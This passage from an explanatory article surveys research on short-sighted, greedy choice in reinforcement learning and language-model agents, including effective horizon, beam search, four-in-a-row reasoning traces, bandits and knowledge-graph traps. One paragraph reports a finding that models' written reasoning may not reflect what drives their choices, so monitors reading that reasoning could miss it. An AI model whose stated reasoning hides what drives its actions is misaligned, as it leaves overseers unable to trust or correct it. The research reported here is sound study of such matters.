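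If a problem has two actions and 20 decisions, and the algorithm needs only k = 1 and m = 8, the effective horizon is 1 + log₂ 8 = 4. The algorithm then takes 6,400 steps, compared with a worst case of about 10 million for a problem of this size. For the first 50 decisions of Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This limits the algorithm to about 180 million steps, which is far below the worst case of 10^25 but still over a hundred times as many as PPO needed.

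An environment can have a long effective horizon even if greedy choice on the exact random-play values is optimal. Suppose only one sequence of 20 actions earns a reward, with two actions available at each step. The correct first action has a slightly higher random-play value than the wrong one, so an agent that knew the exact values would choose correctly. But random play after the correct first action finds the reward about once in 524,288 episodes. Until then, both actions have an average return of zero, and the effective horizon is close to 20.

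Across BRIDGE, the effective horizon, h, was a good predictor of how hard a problem was to learn. Where PPO succeeded, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of steps was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula, though the typical prediction was off by a factor of 31. Calculating h exactly requires a complete table of the environment, so it is more useful for explaining results on small problems than for forecasting results on large ones. It also does not account for a neural network's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

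The follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, introduces randomness through a 25% chance at each step that the environment repeats the agent's previous action. In more than half of the 155 environments, choosing the action with the highest random-play score still achieved at least 95% of the best return, with both returns measured from the lowest possible return.

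Learning those values is harder when the agent may never see the same state twice. The original algorithm solved 26 of the randomised environments. A new version, SQIRL, which estimates the values with a neural network, solved 69, while PPO solved 96. SQIRL solved no environment that both PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, failed to solve. The researchers tuned SQIRL's search depth and number of episodes separately for each environment, and they present it more as a tool for understanding other algorithms than as a competitor.

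Researchers have also studied how short-sighted an agent can be when it explores. Many learning agents usually take the action with the highest estimated long-run value and occasionally take a random one, a method called *ε-greedy*. Suppose an agent has two actions at each step, acts randomly 10% of the time, and must make ten particular random moves in a row to discover a better plan. It will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning is much faster when small departures from the current policy reveal improvements. This result is about finding good value estimates, so it doesn't justify ignoring later rewards.

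### Why random play can see further than immediate reward

The success of greedy choice on random-play scores doesn't show that it will work on immediate reward, because a random-play score includes every reward up to the end of the episode. The courier's fork has no choices after the first, so its random-play values, 5 and 11, are the same as Q*. In the zero-return environment, the random-play values are 0 and 100, so greedy choice on these scores avoids the trap in both problems.

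One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples shows the difference between immediate reward and random-play values. Suppose an agent has two actions at each of 20 steps, and each correct action earns a reward of 1 until the first mistake, after which it earns nothing. Greedy choice on immediate reward always picks the correct action. Now suppose the environment gives the same total reward, but only at the end. Both first actions then have an immediate reward of zero, so greedy choice on immediate reward can't distinguish them. Their random-play values are still almost 2 for the correct action and 0 for the wrong one.

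The benchmark results show the same difference. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a measure based on how many steps of rewards an agent must add up to choose optimally, ignoring all later rewards. Predictions of PPO's number of learning steps were typically off by a factor of 110,000 with this measure, compared with 31 with the effective horizon.

Random-play values, which score an action by its average reward when all later choices are random, can mislead a competent agent. Suppose road E gives a reward of 6, while road F gives nothing at first and leads to a junction where one turn gives 10 and the other gives 0. A driver who turns at random averages 5 on road F, so greedy choice on random-play values takes road E, even though a competent driver would get 10 from road F. One value backup corrects the score by replacing the average at the junction with the value of the better turn. If reaching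 the 10 required several correct turns in a row, the agent would need more backups, and its search would take more computation.

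## Whether language models choose greedily

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a *logit* for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Writing is therefore a sequential decision problem. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition is deterministic because the program always adds the chosen token to the end of the text.

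A language-model agent works the same way, but a single action in its environment, such as a move in a game or a command typed into a computer, takes several tokens, and the agent may write pages of reasoning first. It may therefore be short-sighted in choosing tokens but not actions, or the reverse. For example, it could pick each token short-sightedly and still compare two plans in writing and take the better one.

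The simplest local score in such an agent is the probability of the next token. Some agents instead ask a language model to rate each possible action, and the rating's meaning then depends on the question. The answer to "How relevant is this step?" may have little to do with the rewards. The answer to "How likely is this step to lead to a finished task?" is an estimate of long-run value, though it may be a poor one. A next-token probability is just as ambiguous, because its meaning depends on how the model was trained.

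### The likeliest token and the likeliest message

In *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the token with the highest probability. The usual alternative, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) notes, is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model can begin a two-token message in two ways:

| First token | Probability | Likeliest second token | Probability | Whole message |
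|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn" | 0.6 | "left" | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| "Stop" | 0.4 | "here" | 1.0 | 0.40 |

Greedy decoding starts with "Turn", which has a probability of 0.6, against 0.4 for "Stop". The message it produces has a probability of 0.30, while "Stop here" has a probability of 0.40. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so this problem has the same form as the courier's fork, with log probabilities as rewards. "Turn" has the higher first reward (−0.51 against −0.92) but leads to the lower total (−1.20 against −0.92). A beam search of width two would keep both first words and find the more likely message.

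A next-token probability is the sum of the probabilities of every text that could follow from that token. The 0.6 for "Turn", for example, combines "Turn left" and "Turn right", at 0.30 each. If a program samples tokens according to these probabilities, it produces each message as often as the model's probability for that message specifies. A mismatch arises only when the program picks the most probable token at each step, because the token with the highest total may not begin the single likeliest text.

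Training on next tokens rewards a model for looking ahead at least a little. One of the researchers on an Anthropic study of its model Claude gives an example in a comment on the LessWrong post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The answer to "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" starts with "An", not "A", and to predict that, a model has to work out that "astronomer" comes next.

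A likely text isn't necessarily a good one, though. If most couriers in the training text took road A, a model that imitates the text gives road A a high probability regardless of the reward on road B, because its lookahead predicts what people tend to write.

### How outcomes get into the probabilities

Reinforcement learning can change what the probabilities measure. In a common form, the model writes a complete answer and receives a reward, for example 1 if a mathematical answer is correct. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely. A penalty with strength β keeps the model close to a *reference model*, normally the same model before this stage of training.

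The optimal policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward / β). Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that this formula follows from the objective itself, so it's the same for every training algorithm.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what this means for each token. The best policy gives token a in state s the probability

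π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β),

where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(next state), and

V(s) = β log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a) / β) over all tokens a.

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, and V is 0 once the answer is finished. The equations have the same structure as Bellman's, with a *soft value* V in place of V*. When β is close to zero, V is close to the best return available from the state. When β is very large, V is close to the average return if the reference model makes all the remaining choices, much like the random-play values in the previous section.

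A token's probability can include the value of everything that might follow it, even if the model does no search while generating text. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the computation for inference during training instead of for every input.

The penalty can still make greedy decoding take the wrong road. Suppose the reference model takes road A 90% of the time, and the returns are 5 and 11 as before. With β = 1, the best policy takes road B 98% of the time, so greedy decoding takes it too, but with β = 6, the best policy takes road B only 23% of the time, and greedy decoding takes road A. Above a β of about 2.7, greedy decoding gets a return of only 5 even after perfect training, because the penalty for moving further from the reference model outweighs the extra return from road B.

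Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, reward functions and soft Q functions correspond one to one. Every language model, even one with random parameters, is therefore optimal for some reward. We can recover that reward by subtracting the other two terms from Q, but it may have nothing to do with what anyone wants. Given a score, we can find a reward for which it is optimal, just as we could find an environment in which it earns nothing (Proposition 3.1). We can't tell from either result how well a given model's scores fit a given task.

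In their experiments, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts using pairs of summaries, one of which people had preferred. In one example, they put a wrong salary and a wrong job title into a summary. The wrong words stood out in the scores they derived from the model's probabilities, although the training data had only compared whole summaries.

Beam search with five beams raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the preferred human choice by 10 to 15%. Wider beams produced ever longer summaries and lowered this share, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to over-optimising an imperfect learned reward. As "Stop here" shows, beam search can beat greedy decoding even when every probability correctly sums over all possible continuations, so the gain from five beams isn't proof that the token probabilities failed to reflect long-run value.

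A more direct method is to train the logits to approximate action values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses this method for path-finding, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for any step between unconnected points.

### Whether next-token training is enough

Some researchers doubt that a model can learn to look ahead from ordinary text prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) tests this with a map of several separate paths leading out from a central point. The model has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires following the paths to see which one reaches that endpoint. After that, each point has just one onward connection.

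The difficulty comes from *teacher forcing*, the standard method of training a model to predict each token given the correct earlier tokens. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) explains that the model can then predict every point after the first step by looking up what the previous point connects to, which makes most of its predictions correct without any planning. At test time, a model that has learned only this shortcut has to guess the first step, so with five paths it succeeds about one time in five. In the same paper, models that learned to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides solved the task reliably.

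Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, reply that the training objective isn't to blame. They compare ordinary language models with *energy-based models*, which give a single score to a whole text and so consider all of it at once. The two kinds of model can represent the same probabilities if the token scores satisfy

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next state),

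where V is again a soft value, this time with β = 1 and no separate reference model. They derive this from the chain rule of probability, which breaks the probability of a text into next-token probabilities. They then show that the lowest possible training loss is the same for both kinds of model. A model that reached the minimum under teacher forcing would therefore look ahead as far as the data required.

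The proof assumes that q can take any value for any text, as though the model were an enormous table. A real network has a limited number of parameters and has to compute the value of all possible continuations from the preceding text alone. The number of steps needed to calculate q exactly from r grows exponentially with the length of the text. Blondel and colleagues tested the result on tiny models with small vocabularies and short texts, where they could calculate everything exactly.

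They also bound the effect of errors. If no token score is off by more than e and texts have at most T tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and ideal models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is at most 2Te. Like the bound 2eH on the suboptimality gap, this is loose for long tasks. With 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.001, the bound is 2, which would allow the trained model to write only answers to which the ideal model gives a combined probability of 14%.

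The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Blondel and colleagues prove that a solution with lookahead exists and minimises the loss, but they accept that optimisation can fail to find it, and in the path task it did fail. Whether it fails for a particular model is an empirical question, best tested on a task in which the model has to choose.

### Search trees in four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row and analysed the reasoning the models wrote before each move. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good play. Psychologists have also already studied how people plan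 in it.

The tournament had 27 entrants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with a few models entered at two levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. For 13 entrants, the companies release only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which come from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM, Llama and GPT-OSS families. These 14 entrants wrote 9,696 reasoning traces.

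GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, a diagram of the moves the model considered, the replies it expected and so on. For example, "If I play here, they must block there" becomes a branch of depth 2. A person also converted 140 traces by hand, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's 98.6% of the time.

The language models' search trees had an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and the depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. An earlier study put people's depth in the same game at 4 to 6. The comparison is rough because the earlier study inferred people's depth by fitting a model to their moves, whereas the language models' trees include only what they wrote down.

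Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more games with high reasoning effort than with medium effort. But the benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves, depth didn't predict the win rate, though with so few models they could have missed a modest effect.

### Which parts of the tree affect the move

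A language model can write about a future position without using it to decide, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the deeper parts of the trees affected the choice of move. They compared several formulas for predicting that move. Each formula scores positions by counting features, such as three pieces in a line and pieces near the centre, with weights fitted to each language model's own moves. The formulas differ in which positions they score.

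The *myopic* formula scores the board immediately after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree. The *full-tree* formula scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best option for themselves. With invented scores, the difference looks like this:

| Candidate move | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
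|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | −3 |
| Y | 3 | 2 |

The myopic formula favours X and the full-tree formula favours Y. A third formula mixes the two, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the deeper positions.

The myopic formula predicted moves better than the full-tree formula for all 13 language models with enough data. Only the myopic formula was right in 1,236 cases, and only the full-tree formula in 512. In the mixed formula, the best weight on deeper positions was close to zero for every model. In the earlier study, by contrast, tree search predicted people's moves better.

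"Myopic" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject. The game rewards only winning, and three pieces in a line matter because they may lead to a win. A player who follows the myopic formula is therefore greedy on a rough estimate of long-run value, as in Singh and Yee's theorem, and not on immediate reward. The result shows that the models' choices don't reflect the lookahead they write out, but the models' judgement of the next position may still reflect some knowledge of what usually follows.

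The results may also be biased against the full-tree formula. If a trace explores the opponent's replies to one candidate move but not to another, the formula scores the first move after the opponent has placed another piece and the second before the opponent has replied. A model that examines its preferred move most closely would then appear to choose against the formula. Adjusting for whose turn it is may correct part of this bias.

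Chen and colleagues checked whether their choice of features had favoured the myopic formula. With 15 more general features, that formula still fitted every model better than the full-tree formula. But the weight on deeper positions rose from zero in three cases, to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. These models may have made some use of their deeper search.

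### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A second experiment avoids the formulas altogether. Chen and colleagues took traces from three of the models, deleted selected paragraphs, gave the edited traces back to the model that wrote them and asked for a move straight away. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise just copy it. Deleting only those changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. The table shows how often the move changed after further deletions:

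| Also deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that consider only the chosen move itself | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that consider only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

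Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changes the move, so the reasoning clearly affects it. But nearly all of the effect comes from paragraphs that don't discuss what comes after that move. Restoring the paragraphs about replies lowered the rate by at most 2.1 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues couldn't distinguish from no effect.

However, the models wrote the surviving paragraphs with the deeper analysis still in context, so those paragraphs may contain its conclusions. For example, a model might work through four moves and then write, "So the corner looks strong." That sentence survives the deletion because it mentions only the candidate move. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis to make the final choice. Testing whether the analysis influenced that choice would require deleting it and having the model rewrite everything after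 it.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might ignore deep search. The networks may be bad at passing values back through a tree whose parts are scattered over a long text, or they may rely on other rules of thumb, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Ignoring deep search might also be sensible if a model tracks the board less reliably with each move it looks ahead, because using distant positions could then do more harm than good. Jiang and colleagues found this effect in agents that planned with estimated transitions. The tournament doesn't show which explanation is right, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the models tracked the board when looking ahead.

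Developers sometimes monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Chen and colleagues warn that a reasoning trace may contain a careful search that plays no part in the decision, so a monitor could miss what drives the behaviour. Their data support a limited version of this warning. Someone reading these traces would learn which considerations about the chosen move mattered, but might overestimate how much the deeper analysis affected the choice.

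These results all come from one game, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but they are the most recent and direct evidence on how language models use their own lookahead. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since replaced many of them. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on the leading companies' models without access to the full reasoning.

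### What a model's internal state reveals

A model might do planning inside the network that doesn't show up in its written reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such planning with *probes*, small networks trained to predict something from a model's *hidden states*. These are the lists of numbers the model computes while processing each token. If a probe can predict the final answer from a hidden state early in the reasoning, the model already has some information about where the reasoning will end.

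They tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and a version of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B that they trained by reinforcement learning on the tasks. The 12 tasks ranged from common-sense questions to puzzles that require many steps. In one puzzle, the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models solve this by counting in writing.

The probe did no better than a coin toss until the model had counted the last digit. After the second-to-last digit, it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 for both models. After the last digit, that probability rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. In another puzzle, about whether two points on a map are connected, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

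On questions of knowledge and common sense, the probes often found a signal within the first few tokens, though it was usually vague. Answers read from these early states were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to skip the reasoning. Still, the signal was good enough to identify some easy questions. When Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning wherever the early signal showed very high confidence, it did so for 16.2% of the questions in one common-sense test and none of the counting puzzles, and its average accuracy across the tasks barely changed.

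The probes also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except on the counting puzzle, where that length depends on the number of digits, which is available to the model from the start. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic planning horizon" and mostly work from one step to the next.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the information might be present in a form the probe can't detect. Knowing the result of a calculation early is also different from choosing with the future in mind. Counting digits never involves a step that looks best at the time but leads to a worse result, so a model can count one step at a time and lose nothing. These results limit how much silent planning the models could be doing, but they don't show that the models choose badly.

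Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear case of planning ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced the model's internal steps as it wrote rhyming poetry. Before starting a line, the model had already identified words that could rhyme at the end of it, and it then wrote a line that led up to one of them.

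This is compatible with the counting results. A model can recall a rhyming word at once, and the word lies only a few words ahead. The answer to the counting puzzle depends on every digit, and neither Qwen model could reliably find it without written steps. A model might therefore aim at a distant target that it can recognise immediately and still be unable to work out a long chain of consequences without writing it down. Some of the contrast may also come from the studies' use of different models. Neither study measured whether a model gives up a small reward now for a larger one later. The knowledge-graph experiments in the next section test this.

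### Greed when the rewards are unknown

In research on language models, "greedy" also commonly means sticking with the best option tried so far. The standard test is a *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent has a fixed number of presses to divide among several buttons. Each press gives a random reward, and the agent doesn't know each button's average.

Pressing a button doesn't change what any button pays, but it changes what the agent knows, which is part of its state. Suppose one button always pays 6, and a new button is equally likely to pay 10 every time or 0 every time. A greedy agent compares 6 with an expected 5 and ignores the value of learning what the new button pays, so it never tries the new button and earns 300 from 50 presses. An agent that tries the new button once and then keeps to the better one earns 397 on average.

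Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's 2024 Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given 10 buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models usually stopped trying new buttons after about 10 presses.

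The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the record of earlier presses, even if that button gave low rewards. The largest model mostly avoided this and chose greedily instead.

Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to follow the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) method. UCB adds a bonus to each button's average payment, with a larger bonus for buttons pressed less often. It always selects the button with the highest total, but the bonus encourages exploration. In 87% of cases, the model's written calculation identified the right button. Even then, the model often pressed the best button among those it had already tried. The paper gives the share of these greedy choices as 58% in one place and 64% in another, compared with 21% for the button the model had calculated to be right.

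As in four-in-a-row, the models wrote down useful reasoning but didn't act on it. However, when Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every button once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB. It could choose well among options it had information about, and its main weakness was gathering that information.

After 30,000 updates of reinforcement learning on the payments, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, although the share had fallen at first. An extra reward for pressing an untried button during training raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%. The same kind of training also improved the smallest model's play at noughts and crosses, where moves do change the state. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, it went from losing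 almost every game to drawing on average. This fits the theory that training on outcomes can make a model's choices reflect long-run value, at least in a small game.

Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to show similar failings but didn't test any. In most experiments, they also limited the models to 256 tokens per decision, which left little room to reason. When they doubled the limit during training, the smallest model did as well as the trained model with 9 billion parameters. Later reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they act, so the Gemma 2 figures are a poor guide to how greedily those models choose.

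## Experiments that set traps for language-model agents

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested language-model agents for short-sighted choices by having them answer questions by walking through a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things. A film, for example, might have links to its director and to the country where it was shot. The agent starts at whatever the question mentions and follows one link at a time until it reaches the answer. Its position in the graph is the state, and the link it follows is the action.

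The questions come from three standard sets based on Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. Most questions in WebQSP need one or two links, and those in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) typically need two to four. GrailQA has more complicated combinations. For each question, the researchers cut out a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so missing facts couldn't explain a failure. They kept the language model (by default Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and the scoring of links the same, and compared three rules:

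- *Single step* takes the link with the highest score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores and takes its next step from the best one.
- *Lookahead* tries each link, follows it with the highest-scoring link from there, and compares the sums of the two scores.

### How to build a trap

Suppose the question is "Which country does the director of *Salt Road* come from?" The film, the links and the scores here are invented for illustration:

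| Link from the film | Score | Best score for the next link | Links still needed after this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "filmed in" → Norway | 8 | 1 | no path to the answer |
| "directed by" → Anna Berg | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| "genre" → drama | 2 | 1 | no path to the answer |

The right path goes from the director to her birthplace, Malmö, and from there to Sweden. But the "filmed in" link scores highest because it leads to a country, which is what the question asks for.

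Wang, Wu and colleagues call a first link a myopic trap if it ranks among the top links by score but leads to much worse prospects than some other link, either because the answer can't be reached from it or because the path to the answer is much longer. They don't give a numerical cutoff for either condition. At least one other link must still lead to the answer, so every question remains solvable. They identified the traps from the graph and the scores, without running an agent.

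In the example, "filmed in" is a trap. An agent that considers only the next step takes it and can no longer reach Sweden. An agent that looks ahead compares the totals, 8 + 1 = 9 for "filmed in" and 6 + 9 = 15 for "directed by", and takes "directed by".

### Trap rates, errors and recovery

Averaged over the three sets of questions, the results were:

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
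| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

A step counts as an error here if it leaves every optimal path. The three sets gave similar results, with single-step trap rates ranging from 51.8% on WebQSP to 58.7% on GrailQA.

Accuracy fell as the required path got longer. It fell fastest with single-step choice, only slightly more slowly with beam search, and more slowly still with lookahead. The difference between these selection rules is better evidence of myopia than the decline itself, because all three used the same model, and occasional slips would also make accuracy fall on longer paths.

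The researchers also read 50 failed runs for each method and question set and sorted them into four types: myopic deviations (early choices that looked good but ruined the agent's chances), dead ends, loops and stopping too soon. Myopic deviations were the main type for single-step choice and beam search. They were much less common for lookahead, where loops and early stops made up a larger share of the failures. Part of that increase occurs simply because the four shares must add up to 100%. The types also overlap. For example, following "filmed in" is a myopic deviation that leads to a dead end, so whoever reads the run has to decide which label fits best.

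### Why beam search took more traps

Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute beam search's higher trap rate to its running total of scores, which can amplify misleading ones. The wrong part of a graph may contain many links that look relevant. A trap only has to rank among the top links, so single-step choice sometimes avoids one because a better link scores slightly higher. Beam search can still drop the better link if the links after the trap raise the trap's total.

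The running total alone doesn't explain why beam search took traps three times as often, because lookahead adds up the same scores. A beam search that stops after two steps finds the same best pair of links as two-step lookahead, unless that pair starts with a link ranked below eighth. In the *Salt Road* example, both methods would take "directed by". If the best link from Norway scored 8 instead of 1, the totals would be 16 and 15, and both would take the trap.

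The 71.9% trap rate has at least two possible explanations. Beam search may have extended its paths more than two steps before choosing, which would give misleading totals more steps to build up. Or the figure may count every question for which any of the eight paths contained a trap, in which case a wider beam would have a higher trap rate because it keeps more links. The accuracy results fit the second explanation better, because beam search answered more questions correctly than single-step choice in all 24 comparisons, which covered three question sets, four language models and two agent frameworks.

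### Trap rates and accuracy

The trap rates can't apply to all the questions. On GrailQA, single-step choice took a trap 58.7% of the time and reached the answer after 4.8% of its errors. If these figures covered every question, it could answer at most 44% of them correctly, but its measured accuracy was at least 71.7% with every model and framework. The rates probably come only from questions that contained a trap, and Wang, Wu and colleagues don't report how many did.

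Avoiding traps also improved accuracy less than one might expect from the trap rates. Averaged over models and frameworks, switching from single-step choice to lookahead raised accuracy from 59.8% to 66.5% on CWQ, from 78.2% to 84.7% on WebQSP and from 76.5% to 81.6% on GrailQA.

Changing the model or the framework could help more than adding lookahead. On CWQ, the Llama model answered 46.9% of questions with single-step choice in the Think-on-Graph framework. Lookahead raised this to 52.7%. Keeping single-step choice but replacing the model with GPT-4o raised it to 58.2%, and moving the Llama model to another framework, Plan-on-Graph, raised it to 65.8%. The frameworks differ in several ways, so better scores may not fully explain that last gain. Still, these results don't support the idea that greedy choice itself limits accuracy to a low level.

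### Forcing the first step

Wang, Wu and colleagues also chose the first link for the agent. The three rules performed about equally well after a correct first link, but all of them failed after a trap. The researchers conclude that early short-sighted choices are the main cause of failure on long questions.

Failure after a trap is partly a result of the design, since no rule can reach an answer that the first link has cut off. The result for correct first links is more informative because it shows that the rules differ mainly at the first choice, much as the courier's whole loss of 6 came from the first leg. On short questions, though, an agent has few chances to make a mistake after a correct first link.

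The forced traps also cast doubt on whether lookahead is better at recovering from errors. Lookahead reached the answer after 22.4% of its errors and single-step choice after 5.4%, but they made different errors. Lookahead avoided many of the traps, so its remaining errors were probably milder. When the researchers put every rule in the same trap, lookahead did no better than the others.

### What the experiment can't show about language models

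Single-step choice always takes the highest-scoring link, so its trap rate is the share of tested questions in which that link was a trap. This rate depends entirely on the graph and the scores. Because Wang, Wu and colleagues select traps for their high scores, the test's design makes a rule that maximises the score likely to choose them. The 55.6% trap rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would meet a trap in ordinary work.

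The experiment also imposes the greedy rule on the model. A model that was free to reason might write, "I need the director, so the filming location doesn't matter," and take the right link. The results show what greedy choice does with these particular scores, but not whether language models choose greedily without that rule. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, since Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o came out in 2024.

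### A trap for current models

In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), five language models freely chose actions in short stories where reading the wrong record could ruin the plan. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to make a change, but it cannot change any fact it has read.

In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head on its van and has to go to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that someone loaded the head. A notice names the gate, and a photo shows whether the head stayed behind. The best plan is to read the notice, ignore the photo, and go back to load the head, which always works. Looking at the photo first lowers the chance of success to 30%, because 70% of the time it shows the head still on its stand, and the agent can't change that afterwards.

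The stories are small enough for a program to calculate V* and Q* exactly, so Zhang could measure the step loss of every choice. Thirty of the 60 stories are built around a trap like the photo. Each model played each of them 12 times:

| Model | Read the trap record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
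| GPT-4o-mini (an older model) | 72% | 45% |
| Optimal policy | 0% | 91% |

When Zhang changed the rule so that reading had no side effects, the first four models succeeded 94% of the time, as often as the optimal policy. So their losses under the original rule came from the trap rather than from general trouble with the stories. For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, at least 97% of the total step loss came from decisions to read a record.

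These three models understood the rule. After reading a trap record that blocked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make it. Sonnet tried in 39% of such cases, but nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail. In one story, Haiku worked out that acting at once would succeed with a probability of 0.6, and that a photo might block the change it needed. Haiku had enough information to compare the two options, but it read the photo without comparing them, which lowered the probability of success to 0.3.

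A reminder next to each record, "reading this record can make some changes impossible", cut the trap rate to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. The reminder didn't name the dangerous record, so the models must have been able to identify it themselves. The same reminder given once, in the rule, removed only a third to a half of their trap reads. With the reminder next to each record, the models still read the records they needed in at least 95% of runs, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to read.

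This is better evidence of short-sighted choice than the knowledge-graph trap rates, because the models were free to choose and a high local score wasn't part of the definition of a trap. But reading a record brings no immediate reward, so the models weren't maximizing immediate reward. They may have followed a habit that works in most tasks, where looking at something does no harm. The rates also depend on the wording. When Zhang rephrased the rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet's trap rate rose by another 21 percentage points. The results also vary too much between models for any single rate to describe current language models.

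### Free choice on Wikipedia

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, tested free choice on a graph much larger than those in the question-answering experiments. The model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another within 30 clicks. At each step, it gets the name of the target, the list of pages it has visited and up to 50 links. The share of games solved fell steeply with the length of the shortest route:

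| Model | 3–4 clicks | 5–6 clicks | 7–8 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 9.3% | 0.0% |

In these games, Ziomek and colleagues used only pages from which a player can reach every other page, so a wrong click wastes time but never loses the game by itself. However, the model lacks information about where the links on the next page lead, which may explain many of its failures.

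The researchers read 18 games by each of two models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 planned to go through a broad, well-connected page in 72% of its games, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 94%. In one game, Gemini 3 had to get from a small French commune to "Fibrin", a protein involved in blood clotting. It chose "France" and listed possible routes from there through health care and medicine. A score based only on similarity to the target would hardly favour "France", so this choice doesn't look myopic.

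The models had more difficulty when a plan failed. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hardest games and solved only 10% of those, but it solved all the others. Claude Opus 4.5 revisited a page in 92% of the hardest games and solved about 12% of those. (Another passage in the paper gives 1%, but this is inconsistent with the model's overall success rate of 18%.) In the games the researchers read, the models usually noticed that they were looping but often continued.

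### Mistakes that are hard to undo

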